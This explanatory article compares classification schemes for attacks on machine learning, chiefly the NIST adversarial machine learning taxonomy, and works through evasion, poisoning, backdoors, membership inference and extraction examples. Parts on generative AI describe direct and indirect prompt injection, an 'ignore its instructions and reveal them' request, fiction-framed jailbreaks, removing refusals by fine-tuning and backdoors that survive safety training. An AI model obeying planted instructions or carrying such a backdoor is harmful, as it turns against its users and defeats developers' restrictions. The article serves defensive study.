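# Taxonomies of machine learning attacks: what NIST, ENISA and similar schemes include and leave out

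## How attacks on machine learning are classified

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. A spam filter learns from old mail, a car's camera system from labelled photographs of roads, and a chatbot from a large share of the public internet, and an attacker can exploit how each one learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts more than 11,000 references on the subject from 2021 to July 2024. Several other organisations have also tried to classify the attacks, including ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency; MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation; and OWASP, a foundation that works on software security.

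The schemes differ in what they cover and how they sort it. Some include only deliberate attacks, while others also include accidents. Merging several schemes into one list will probably count some attacks twice. Comparing them requires a few basic terms for attacks and some idea of what makes a classification good.

### Training, deployment and the main attacks

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm sets the parameters so that the function's output fits a set of examples. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with the correct answer, such as an email with the label "spam" or a photograph with the label "stop sign". After training, the model is deployed and receives inputs that nobody has labelled. *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) divides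 the lifecycle into finer stages: collecting data, building a dataset, training and testing the model, fitting it into a larger system, and perhaps training it again later. The stages matter because an attack at one stage can cause harm at a much later one. For example, if someone corrupts data during collection, the harm appears only once the system is running.

Most of the classic attacks concern predictive AI, NIST's name for systems that output a label, a score or a forecast. In *evasion*, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model makes an error, without changing the model itself. The standard example is putting stickers on a stop sign so that a camera system reads it as a speed limit sign. *Poisoning* means tampering with the training data or the model so that the model learns what the attacker wants, as when a spammer sends a filter misleading mail that it will later train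 on. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a chosen trigger. For example, an attacker could train a face recognition system on added photographs in which everyone wearing a certain pair of glasses is labelled with the name of an authorised employee. The system would then work normally, except that it would identify the attacker as that employee when he wore the glasses.

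Other attacks seek information rather than trying to change the model's answers. *Membership inference* means working out whether a given record was in the training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on, so an outsider who queries a model built from an HIV clinic's files and gets an unusually confident prediction for one man's record has reason to think that he was a patient there. *Model extraction* means learning a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. A rival might send a paid service many thousands of inputs and train a copy on the answers. The copy then helps with evasion, because inputs that fool one model often fool another.

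Generative AI, in NIST's usage, covers systems that produce text, images or other content. Attacks on these systems can be written in ordinary language. In *direct prompt injection*, a user's input overrides the instructions set by the application's designer, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions and reveal them. In *indirect prompt injection*, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, for example in white text on a white web page. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer has restricted, such as a poison recipe presented as a scene in a novel. One message can be both a direct injection and a jailbreak if it gets the shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions and produce restricted output. These attacks can do more harm when the model runs inside an *agent*, software that calls a model repeatedly and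 lets it act through tools such as an email program, because a hidden instruction can then cause the agent to send a message or delete a file.

### Attacks, threats, vulnerabilities and accidents

The stop sign example also helps distinguish some terms that security writers use loosely. The model's sensitivity to small changes in an image is a *vulnerability*, a weakness that an attack can exploit or an accident can trigger. Putting stickers on the sign is an *attack*, a deliberate act by an adversary meant to make a system fail, leak information or serve the adversary. If mud on the sign causes the same misreading, that is an accidental failure. *Threat* is the broadest term and covers anything that could harm the system, including both stickers and mud. Kawamoto and colleagues take similar definitions from the ISO/IEC 27000 family of security standards, in which a threat is a potential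 cause of harm and a vulnerability does no harm by itself.

*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a NIST draft numbered IR 8269, defines threats by the types of attack and the settings in which attacks may occur. It excludes design flaws and biased data because they are unintentional. The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues makes the same exclusion. There is a case for this, since an opponent, unlike a coding error, adapts to a defence. But the distinction depends on intent, and an engineer looking at a log of misread signs may have no evidence of it.

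A narrower distinction goes back to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which uses "attack" only for actions against the learning system and "intrusion" for a break-in to the computers it protects. Someone who trains a network's detector to overlook a break-in, and then breaks in, has committed both an attack and an intrusion.

### What makes a good classification

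People use the word "taxonomy" for at least four different things. In the strict sense, a taxonomy sorts items into defined classes by stated principles. Each principle is a question, or *dimension*, such as what the attacker wants or at which lifecycle stage the attack happens. NIST publishes a taxonomy of this kind. MITRE's ATLAS is a knowledge base that arranges concrete techniques by the stage of an actual attack at which an adversary would use them. Kawamoto and colleagues describe their own general taxonomy as "orthogonal" to it. OWASP publishes lists of risks, ranked by how pressing its contributors consider them. The fourth kind is a list compiled from several earlier sources, which uses the principles of those sources, often more than one at once.

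This confusion is older than machine learning security. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (1998), Howard and Longstaff reviewed earlier ways of sorting computer attacks and treated lists of terms, lists of categories, empirical lists and matrices separately. Such distinctions are still worth making because a top-ten list is meant to leave out most risks, whereas a taxonomy that leaves out most attacks has failed.

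Howard and Longstaff's tests for a taxonomy in the strict sense are still useful. The classes should be mutually exclusive, so that each attack fits in only one; exhaustive, so that they cover every possibility; and unambiguous, which in practice means that two people classifying the same attack choose the same class. Europol's *Common Taxonomy for Law Enforcement and CSIRTs*, which police forces share with computer incident response teams, also uses mutually exclusive categories.

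A list with "poisoning" and "backdoor" as separate classes fails the test of exclusivity, because attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning. Adding a class called "other" makes any list exhaustive but no more useful. A list that was once exhaustive can also become incomplete over time. CESNET's *Types of incidents and taxonomies in the wild mapped to mkII*, a comparison from the Czech research network, gives Howard and Longstaff's own scheme as an example of a rigid taxonomy that could not keep up with new kinds of incident.

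Categories are especially hard to keep exclusive in a tree, the most familiar form of classification, because each item has only one parent. Suppose the main branches are the attacker's goals. Poisoning can let one spam message through a filter or ruin the filter for all mail, so it belongs on two branches. The compiler must either choose one and lose information or list poisoning twice. Using lifecycle stages as the main branches creates the same problem, since the goal of getting spam through then appears under both training and deployment. In the tree in NIST's 2025 index, for example, Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under four goals.

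Sorting attacks by several dimensions avoids having to choose one. Each attack gets one category in each dimension, so poisoning as a method can be combined with any goal. Categories then have to be mutually exclusive only within a dimension, which is easier to arrange. General computer security had schemes like this too; Simmons, Ellis and Shiva review one by Kjaerland that records an attack's method of operation, source, target and impact. However, the number of classes grows quickly. Three dimensions with two categories each give 8 classes, but five dimensions with four categories each give 1,024, and many of those would be empty.

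### The Barreno scheme

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published the first influential scheme for classifying attacks on machine learning, with a network intrusion detector as the running example. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) extended the scheme and applied it to spam filtering. Both papers concern a classifier that sorts inputs into harmful and benign. Its errors are either false negatives, which let harmful inputs through, or false positives, which block benign ones.

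Barreno and colleagues classify attacks along three dimensions. *Influence* is causative if the attacker alters training through control over training data, and exploratory if the attacker probes or exploits the finished model without changing its training. *Security violation* separates integrity attacks, which get harmful items accepted, from availability attacks, which make the system unusable, usually by getting good items blocked. *Specificity* is targeted if the attack aims at one or a few inputs, and indiscriminate if it aims at a wide class of them. These dimensions give eight combinations, and the paper illustrates each with an attack on a spam filter.

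| Influence and specificity | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the filter to miss one planned spam message | Train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Train the filter to miss any one of several variants | Train the filter to block normal mail broadly |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam message | Flood one chosen inbox with unwanted replies |
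| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise any spam that will get through | Flood any of several inboxes with unwanted replies |

In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" can first send the innocent "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The messages are the same to a filter that looks at single words and ignores their order. If the filter learns that the innocent message is acceptable, it will tend to accept the sales pitch as well.

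Each of these dimensions changes a different part of a game that Barreno and colleagues wrote down in 2010, which is a good reason to treat them as separate questions. The defender chooses a learning procedure H. The attacker chooses a procedure A_E, which shapes the data that the model will meet in use, and in a causative attack also a procedure A_T, which shapes the training data X. Training produces a classifier f = H(X). The defender's loss is the sum of a cost C(x, f(x), y) over every item x, with true label y, in the evaluation data. Influence determines whether the attacker can choose A_T. Security violation determines whether the high costs fall on false negatives or on false positives, and specificity determines whether they fall on a few items or on many.

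Attacks on SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each word by how strongly it suggests spam, illustrate the scheme. In what Barreno and colleagues call a dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages containing a very large vocabulary. The filter trains on them as spam and starts to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. In the researchers' tests, these messages used vocabulary from Usenet discussion groups and made up 1% of training inboxes of about 1,000 emails. The share of legitimate mail that the filter recognised fell from 97% to 47%. The scheme classifies this attack as causative, indiscriminate and aimed at availability. A focused attack instead uses words that the attacker guesses will occur in one legitimate email, so its classification differs only in being targeted.

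That difference determined how well the group's defence worked. The defence trains a filter with and without each new message and rejects any message that makes the filter noticeably worse. It caught every dictionary message, but only 7% of focused messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. Harm aimed at a single future email rarely shows up in a general accuracy check. A defender who recorded both attacks only as "poisoning" would have no warning that this defence misses most focused messages.

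The altered stop sign is harder to classify. The attack is exploratory because it leaves the training data unchanged. It is targeted if the attacker cares about one sign at one junction, and indiscriminate if the stickers are meant to work on any sign. An integrity attack makes something harmful pass as benign, but a speed limit sign is not the benign version of a stop sign. Integrity is still the closest category if the altered sign is treated as hostile input that the system fails to detect. Barreno and colleagues acknowledged this limit, restricting their 2010 analysis to two classes and leaving systems with more classes to future work.

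### What the scheme could not express

The most obvious gap was theft of information. Membership inference causes neither false negatives nor false positives, so the original scheme had no category for it under security violation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), written partly by members of the Berkeley group, added privacy as a third category, bringing the total to 12 cells (2 × 3 × 2). Membership inference fits the new category. Model extraction fits less well, because the paper defines a privacy violation as harm to the secrecy or privacy of the system's users, and a stolen model may harm only the company that built it.

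The taxonomy does not include attacker knowledge as a dimension, although it can matter as much as the dimensions that are included. In the focused attacks on SpamBayes, at 1% contamination, the filter still recognised 78% of the target emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of their words, but none when the attacker had guessed every word. The taxonomy puts both attacks in the same cell. Huang and colleagues discuss what an adversary may know of the algorithm, the features it uses and the data, but they treat this separately from the taxonomy's dimensions.

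The scheme also handles backdoors and direct tampering poorly. An attacker who uses a backdoor acts during training and again when presenting the trigger. The 2010 game allows for both moves, but the label "causative" does not distinguish a backdoor from ordinary poisoning. Read strictly, the scheme has no cell for an attacker who edits the model's parameters or code without going through the training data.

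The scheme does not pass the older tests cleanly either. Barreno and colleagues present specificity as a spectrum, so the line between targeted and indiscriminate attacks is a matter of judgement, and they file some published attacks under both. The meaning of availability also shifted. In 2006 it covered floods of errors, whether false positives or false negatives, but in 2010 the group tied it mainly to false positives. Huang and colleagues give both versions in the same paper. If an attack lets in so much spam that users switch the filter off, it can count as an attack on availability under the 2006 wording, but the 2010 emphasis on false positives suggests classing it as an attack on integrity.

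The exploratory availability category includes attacks that need no mistake by the learner, such as flooding an inbox with bounced mail and angry replies. Barreno and colleagues remark that almost any conventional denial-of-service attack would fall into this category, which is hard to reconcile with their 2006 rule that an attack targets a learner. They suspected that such attacks on the learning component itself were rare because somebody without influence over training has easier ways to cause disruption.

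### From academic papers to an official draft

NIST's draft IR 8269, dated October 2019, linked schemes like this one to official ones. Four of its five authors worked at MITRE. Tabassi and colleagues reviewed more than a dozen surveys and taxonomies found through keyword searches, including the three Berkeley papers, and selected the themes and terms that seemed most common. The result is roughly an average of the field in 2018 and 2019, when most research concerned image classifiers. It keeps "causative" as a synonym for poisoning and "exploratory" as a name for attacks on a finished model.

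The draft has three main branches: attacks, defences and consequences. It divides attacks further by target, by technique and, now as a separate category, by the attacker's knowledge. In a *white-box* attack the attacker knows the model completely, in a *black-box* attack the attacker has only examples of its inputs and outputs, and *gray-box* covers everything between. Tabassi and colleagues separated consequences from the attacker's intent because consequences also depend on the defences in place, so an attacker who wants to cause a crash may only make the model slightly less certain.

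That branch also handles the stop sign example better than the Berkeley scheme could, because it distinguishes four goals. An attacker may want only to lower the model's confidence that the sign is a stop sign, to have the sign classified as anything else, to have any input classified as a speed limit sign, or to have this particular stop sign classified as a speed limit sign. Specificity in Barreno's sense covers which inputs are misclassified but not which wrong answer the attacker wants, and for a car the wrong answer matters a good deal.

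The terminology was less settled than the tree. The glossary has 104 entries, several of them cross-referenced synonyms, but no entry for backdoors. It cites the 2006 paper and defines an attack as an action against a learning system "to cause malfunction", although a membership inference attack can succeed against a system that never malfunctions. Its entry for membership attacks covers both whether a record was in the training data and whether it merely comes from the same distribution, though only an answer to the first question would expose the clinic's patient.

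NIST never finalized IR 8269, replacing it in March 2023 with a draft of a new taxonomy, AI 100-2, which it published in final form in January 2024 (Tabassi et al., NIST publication record). The 2025 edition sorts attacks by type of system, lifecycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

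## The NIST taxonomy: dimensions, attack classes and identifiers

NIST released the 2025 edition of its taxonomy, AI 100-2e2025, on 24 March 2025. Its authors are Apostol Vassilev (NIST), Alina Oprea (Northeastern University), Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson (Cisco), Xander Davies (UK AI Security Institute) and Maia Hamin (US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST). They reviewed the research literature, talked to specialists, drew on their own research and revised a draft after outside comments.

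The taxonomy is voluntary guidance for people who design, test, run or govern AI systems. According to a footnote, it creates no legal requirement or defence, but NIST hopes that the writers of other standards will adopt its terms. The taxonomy concentrates on widely studied attacks that still work, so an attack it omits may still be harmful.

When NIST released the March 2025 edition, it planned to publish updates every year. In December 2026 that edition was still the latest final version, although a draft successor was open for comment.

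### System type and lifecycle stage

The taxonomy classifies an attack by five dimensions: the type of AI system, the lifecycle stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

System type comes first because it divides the document into two halves, one for predictive AI and one for generative AI. The two can overlap. A language model that labels customer reviews as positive or negative is a generative model doing a predictive task, a use that Vassilev and colleagues mention. An engineer securing such a system probably needs both halves.

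The NIST taxonomy has two main lifecycle stages, training and deployment, whereas Kawamoto and colleagues distinguish several more. The taxonomy classifies attacks by when the attacker acts, not when the damage appears, so poisoning is a training-stage attack.

The NIST taxonomy pairs the stage with the learning method, which affects what an attacker can reach. In federated learning, for example, many participants train one model by sending updates to a central server instead of sharing their data. A dishonest participant can send a harmful update, and most research on tampering directly with a model's parameters concerns this setting.

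Training a generative model usually takes several steps, often at different organisations. One company trains a foundation model, a general model that others can adapt, on text and images from the internet. Another then fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular use. Attackers can target both steps. Some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and replace their content. A weakness that enters the foundation model this way can reach every application built on it.

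### Three goals for predictive AI and a fourth for generative AI

The taxonomy defines an attacker's goals by the system property the attacker wants to violate. An *availability breakdown* disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. An *integrity violation* makes the system work against its intended purpose and produce the output the attacker wants. A *privacy compromise* leaks restricted or proprietary information.

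These definitions solve some of the problems with the Berkeley scheme. The altered stop sign is now plainly an integrity violation, because the definition requires only a wrong output that suits the attacker. Model extraction, such as a rival copying a paid model, is clearly a privacy compromise even if no customer's data leaks. Computer security specialists usually call this third property confidentiality, but Vassilev and colleagues follow machine learning researchers in using "privacy" for secrets about the model as well as about people.

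An attack on availability no longer has to cause errors. In an *energy-latency attack*, an attacker sends inputs chosen to make the model do as much computation as possible. The service slows down and uses more electricity, though every answer may be correct.

Attacks on generative AI can have the same three goals or a fourth, *misuse enablement*, in which the attacker gets around technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use, for example by using a jailbreak to get a poison recipe. Read literally, the definition of an integrity violation covers this too, since the model works against its intended purpose and gives the attacker what he wants. The separate goal is still useful because the victims differ. A hidden instruction that corrupts a chatbot's summary usually harms the person using the chatbot, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the harm falls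 on someone else.

The NIST taxonomy defines misuse enablement as getting around a restriction on a model's use, whatever the resulting harm. It does not need a list of forbidden subjects because much the same tricks defeat a refusal whether the subject is poison or fraud. Under this definition, using a model with no restrictions to write fraudulent emails does not count as misuse enablement.

### What the attacker can do and what the attacker knows

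Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive AI and four for attacks on generative AI. Three appear in both lists.

| Capability | What it means | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Adding or changing some of the training samples | Yes | Yes |
| Model control | Changing the model's parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Query access | Sending inputs to the model and seeing its outputs | Yes | Yes |
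| Testing data control | Altering the inputs that a deployed model receives | Yes | No |
| Label limit | Supplying training samples without choosing their labels | Yes | No |
| Source code control | Changing the code of the learning algorithm or its libraries | Yes | No |
| Resource control | Changing documents or web pages that the model reads while running | No | Yes |

Label limit is a restriction on the attacker, who cannot choose how training data is labelled. This is common in malware detection, where anyone can upload a file to a shared database but antivirus programs decide whether to label it malicious. The attacker therefore has to poison the model with correctly labelled files. Researchers call this *clean-label* poisoning.

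Direct prompt injection uses query access, while indirect prompt injection uses resource control, meaning control over material the model reads. Indirect injection works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The distinction matters to defenders because banning abusive users doesn't stop someone who plants instructions on a web page.

A developer's own decisions can give attackers a capability. Publishing a model's parameters gives everyone model control over their own copies, and selling a fine-tuning service gives customers model control to a lesser degree. Attackers can use either to train away a model's refusals, which the taxonomy calls *fine-tuning circumvention*.

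The last dimension is the attacker's knowledge, which again ranges from white-box (full knowledge) to black-box. Assuming full knowledge is often unrealistic, but it lets a defender test a system against the worst case, including an attacker who knows about the defences. A gray-box attacker may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data that resembles the training data.

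Knowledge differs from capability, since an attacker may be able to read a model's parameters but not change them. An attacker can make up for missing knowledge with queries, for example by using them to train a copy of the model and developing the attack on the copy. Other black-box methods search for a successful input by querying the target directly, and recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

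### How the figures connect goals, capabilities and attacks

Two diagrams, one for each type of system, combine much of this. The predictive AI diagram has three circles, each with a goal at its centre. Capabilities form the outer ring, with labels for the attack classes they make possible. On the integrity circle, for instance, testing data control leads to evasion, and query access leads to black-box evasion.

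The diagram is perhaps more useful for going from an attacker's capability to the attacks it allows. Suppose a company sells access to an image classifier but lets no outsider touch its training data, code or parameters. Its security team can look for query access on each circle. On the availability circle, query access leads to energy-latency attacks; on the integrity circle, to black-box evasion; and on the privacy circle, to model extraction, membership inference and two other ways of learning about the training data. This gives the team a short list of attacks to test for without guessing who the attacker will be.

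The generative AI diagram works the same way but has a fourth circle for misuse. Some attacks appear on several circles because one technique can serve several goals. A *direct prompting attack*, the taxonomy's term for any attack by the system's main user through query access, appears on all four. Jailbreaks appear as a special case of it.

Neither diagram shows the lifecycle stage separately, but a reader can usually infer it from the attacker's capability. The attacker's knowledge is harder to infer and appears only in the name of black-box evasion, so a label alone does not fully classify an attack.

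### Two attacks classified in full

The table below applies all five dimensions to a backdoor planted in training images and to a membership inference query.

| Dimension | Backdoor in training images | Membership inference query |
|---|---|---|
| System type | Predictive AI, supervised learning | Predictive AI, supervised learning |
| Lifecycle stage | Training, with the trigger used at deployment | Deployment |
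| Goal | Integrity violation (NISTAML.02) | Privacy compromise (NISTAML.03) |
| Capability | Training data control, including labels, and testing data control | Query access |
| Knowledge | Black-box, if the attacker knows nothing about the model | Black-box, if the attacker sees only the model's answers |
| Attack class | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Membership inference (NISTAML.033) |

A backdoor attack could target a company that trains a road sign classifier on photographs that volunteers upload and label. An attacker uploads photographs of stop signs with a small white square in one corner and labels them "speed limit". Most of the stop signs in the dataset have no square, so the model still learns to recognise ordinary stop signs, but it also learns to classify those with the square as "speed limit". Once the classifier is running in cars, the attacker sticks a white square on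 a real stop sign, and the classifier mistakes it for a speed limit sign. The BadNets paper first demonstrated this kind of attack in 2017.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker has to alter the training data and later the test input, such as a sign. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and testing data. Listing the attacker's capabilities therefore separates backdoors from ordinary poisoning, which the Berkeley label "causative" could not do.

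Small changes to the scenario change the identifier. If the company's staff label the photographs, the attacker must use correctly labelled images, and the attack becomes a clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021), which typically needs more poisoned samples. If the attacker changes the model's parameters directly, the attack is model poisoning (NISTAML.026). If the company downloads a model that its supplier has already poisoned, the identifier is NISTAML.051. All four attacks could make the car misread the same sign, so an investigator cannot tell from the misreading alone which one occurred.

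The second example returns to the attacker who wants to know whether one man's record helped to train an HIV clinic's model. The simplest method relies on the *loss*, a measure of how far a prediction is from the right answer. If the model gives the correct label a probability p, a common measure of loss is −ln p. Training reduces the loss on the training records, so the attacker submits the man's record and guesses that he was a patient if the loss is below a threshold τ:

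−ln p < τ

Suppose τ is 0.10. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.98, the loss is about 0.02 and the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. If the probability is 0.80, the loss is about 0.22 and the attacker guesses that it was not. The usual choice for τ is the average loss on the training examples, which an outsider would have to estimate.

This method makes mistakes because some records are easy to predict even if the model has never seen them. A more careful attacker trains *shadow models*, which imitate the target, on data the attacker knows. In one version, called LiRA, the attacker uses them to learn how a model's outputs differ between records inside and outside the training set, then tests which pattern the target's output on the man's record fits better. Other versions train thousands of shadow models, which takes a lot of computation. Vassilev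 and colleagues report that these versions are about as precise as the simple loss test when the attacker can tolerate few false positives.

All these methods have the identifier NISTAML.033, but they require different attacker knowledge. Training shadow models takes many records similar to the clinic's own. The NIST taxonomy lists access to such data as a typical gray-box assumption, yet it also cites shadow model attacks as examples of black-box work. Two careful people could therefore classify the same attack differently, so the knowledge dimension does not fully pass Howard and Longstaff's test of being unambiguous. Recording exactly what the attacker had is safer than relying on a label such as "gray-box".

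### The NISTAML identifiers

NIST introduced the identifiers in 2025. Each starts with NISTAML, for NIST and adversarial machine learning, followed by a number. The first two digits identify a broad group, such as .03 for privacy compromises, and a third identifies an attack class, such as .033 for membership inference. The index at the front of the document lists them in two trees, shown here side by side without the NISTAML prefix.

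| Group | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability violations (.01) | Model poisoning (.011), clean-label poisoning (.012), data poisoning (.013), energy-latency (.014) | Data poisoning (.013), indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018) |
| Integrity violations (.02) | Clean-label poisoning (.012), clean-label backdoor (.021), evasion (.022), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024), black-box evasion (.025), model poisoning (.026) | Data poisoning (.013), indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024), misaligned outputs (.027) |
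| Privacy compromises (.03) | Model extraction (.031), reconstruction (.032), membership inference (.033), property inference (.034) | Indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018), backdoor poisoning (.023), membership inference (.033), prompt extraction (.035), leaking information from user interactions (.036), training data attacks (.037), data extraction (.038), compromising connected resources (.039) |
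| Misuse violations (.04) | None | Prompt injection (.018) |
| Supply chain attacks (.05) | Model poisoning (.051) | Model poisoning (.051) |

*Targeted poisoning* changes the model's answer for a few chosen inputs, without a trigger. *Reconstruction* recovers the content of training records, while *property inference* reveals something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of people in it who belong to a certain group. *Prompt extraction* gets a chatbot to disclose its designer's hidden instructions.

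A class usually keeps its number when it appears in a second group. Prompt injection is .018 under all four goals, even though the number begins with the digits for availability. Readers therefore can't tell the attacker's goal from the number alone, and a report that uses the number should also state the goal. Model poisoning is an exception and has a different number in each of its three groups. Since June 2025, NIST's publication page has carried a notice of an error on the first page of the index.

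Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, slides for a conference on software supply chains, explained that the identifiers let people refer to a particular attack and its mitigations instead of to a long document. He also expected companies to build products that check compliance against the identifiers and universities to plan courses around them, and he thought NIST might offer the taxonomy through a programming interface.

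A hospital buying a diagnostic model, for example, could ask the seller for test results on NISTAML.033 (membership inference). If it asked for "privacy testing" instead, it might get a report on model extraction, a different risk that mainly affects the seller.

### Mitigations and what NIST expects of them

Mitigations have no identifiers. Vassilev and colleagues discuss them next to the attacks they address, so a reader who follows NISTAML.023 from the index finds the defences in the section on backdoors. The privacy attacks share one discussion of mitigations.

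This arrangement prevents some mistakes. For instance, the Berkeley group's defence for spam filters appears under availability poisoning, the kind of attack it worked against. NIST warns that targeted poisoning attacks are "notoriously challenging to defend against" and recommends, among other measures, controlling who can change the training data and recording where it came from.

The NIST taxonomy lists several defences against backdoors. A developer can clean the training data by looking for unusual clusters, try to reconstruct the trigger, or inspect the finished model for signs of tampering. Each has a weakness that an attacker can exploit. Cleaning works best when there are many poisoned samples, and reconstruction generally assumes a trigger with a fixed pattern, such as a white square on a stop sign. One method of inspection requires training thousands of shadow models. Without some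 assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary feature of the data, because the learning algorithm treats both as useful patterns.

NIST considers three defenses against evasion the most promising. *Adversarial training* adds altered inputs with the correct labels to the training data, but it takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Randomized smoothing* classifies an input under random noise and chooses the most likely answer. It can guarantee that no sufficiently small change will alter the result, though typically only for some inputs. *Formal verification* proves mathematically that a network resists certain changes, but it does not yet scale to large models.

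Claims about defences call for caution because one group of researchers defeated 10 methods for detecting altered inputs, and another got past 13 published defences. The researchers conclude that anyone who proposes a defence should also try to break it with attacks designed specifically for it.

Privacy has a stronger kind of protection. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect the result of a computation. In its original form, a training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

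Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The parameter ε is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller value means more privacy. When ε is 1, an attacker who starts with even odds that the man was a patient can guess correctly at most about 73% of the time. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker works, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Adding enough noise to achieve a small ε makes a model less accurate, so organisations often choose large values. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release. In the formula above, that value allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 300 million, so the formal guarantee alone provides almost no protection. Actual privacy may be much better than this worst case. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend auditing models by attacking them, for example by planting distinctive false records in the training data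 and checking whether they can be detected in the output.

Differential privacy also protects against only some of the attacks in its group. It limits membership inference and reconstruction, but it does not prevent model extraction because it protects the data, not the model. Researchers have found that it does not reliably stop property inference either. Query limits can slow model extraction, but a determined attacker with enough resources can get around them.

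Developers can defend against direct prompting attacks by training the model to refuse harmful requests and testing it with known attacks before release. After release, they can filter its inputs and outputs and watch for abusive users. None of these defences is dependable. A filter that is a language model can also be attacked, and it may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

NIST therefore suggests designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. To limit the harm from indirect prompt injection, a designer might use two models with different permissions. The model that reads unfamiliar web pages would have no access to the user's email, so a hidden instruction could corrupt a summary but could not send a message. This seems the most useful advice in the half of the document on generative AI, because it does not depend on the designer's instructions overriding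 the attacker's.

The NIST taxonomy also cites two theoretical limits. One result shows that no model-based detector can block every forbidden output. According to another, if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. That prompt may be very hard to find, and the taxonomy still recommends testing because it makes attacks harder, but passing a test cannot show that a model is safe from all prompts. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof on the subject, based on the logic behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

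### What changed between the editions

The previous edition, published in January 2024, is numbered AI 100-2e2023, so some people call it the 2023 edition. Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce and Anderson wrote it without the two government AI institutes. It had the same five dimensions and nearly the same diagram for predictive AI. Most of the changes since then concern generative AI.

The largest is the fourth goal, which the January 2024 edition called "abuse" and defined as repurposing a system's intended use to achieve the attacker's own objectives. It covered both users who asked a model for hate speech or malicious code and third parties who hid instructions that made a chatbot recommend a fraudulent website. In one example, researchers got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

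"Misuse" in the 2025 edition is narrower than the earlier "abuse" because it requires someone to get around a restriction. The 2025 edition moves fraudulent recommendations, links to malware and self-spreading instructions to integrity, where the Einstein example would now belong as well. This is an improvement, because the old definition fitted almost any successful attack. Simply replacing "abuse" with "misuse" in older records would put some of them under the wrong goal. The word "abuse" still appears in the 2025 edition's list of keywords.

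The 2024 edition also defined a jailbreak as a direct prompt injection whose purpose was abuse. The 2025 edition introduced "direct prompting attack" as the wider term and kept "direct prompt injection" for cases in which the user's text competes with more trusted instructions, such as those from an application's designer. A jailbreak of a model that has no such instructions is therefore a direct prompting attack but not a prompt injection. The index, however, lists the whole class of direct prompting attacks as prompt injection.

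The January 2024 edition already had a section on supply chain attacks, which began with files that run harmful code when a program loads a model from them. The 2025 edition drops the subsection on these files, presumably because the flaw lies in the file format and would exist without any machine learning. It covers poisoned models in more detail, including backdoors that survive later fine-tuning and safety training, and gives supply chain attacks a group in the index. The section is more focused as a result, but readers have to look elsewhere for information on dangerous model files. Vassilev still warned about these files in his 2025 slides.

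The list of attacker capabilities for generative AI had a related change. The 2024 version included source code control, with malicious models in public repositories as an example. The 2025 version replaces this with model control, which adds attackers who use a fine-tuning service or published parameters to remove a model's refusals.

Agents received somewhat more attention in the 2025 edition. The 2024 edition mentioned them only in a list of ways that applications use language models. The 2025 edition has a short section on agents and a glossary entry, and its new section on benchmarks includes tests made for them. It describes research on agent security as still in its early stages.

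The 2025 edition also added the index, which gives property inference its own identifier, and sections on evasion and poisoning outside the laboratory. It changed the definition of availability too. The 2024 edition defined an availability attack as an indiscriminate attack on the model's performance, which fit poisoning better than a flood of slow queries. The 2025 definition, which concerns other users' access, covers both.

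On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft that may replace this edition. NIST (2026) describes it as a report on "Super Intelligence" (SI), using that term in place of AI, and numbers it SP 2400-102e2026, in a new series. The draft concentrates on attacks against agents and has a separate index for them, whereas the 2025 edition gave them only a short section. Its abstract still bases the taxonomy on lifecycle stages and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so the main structure seems likely to remain. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026.

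## What the NIST taxonomy leaves out

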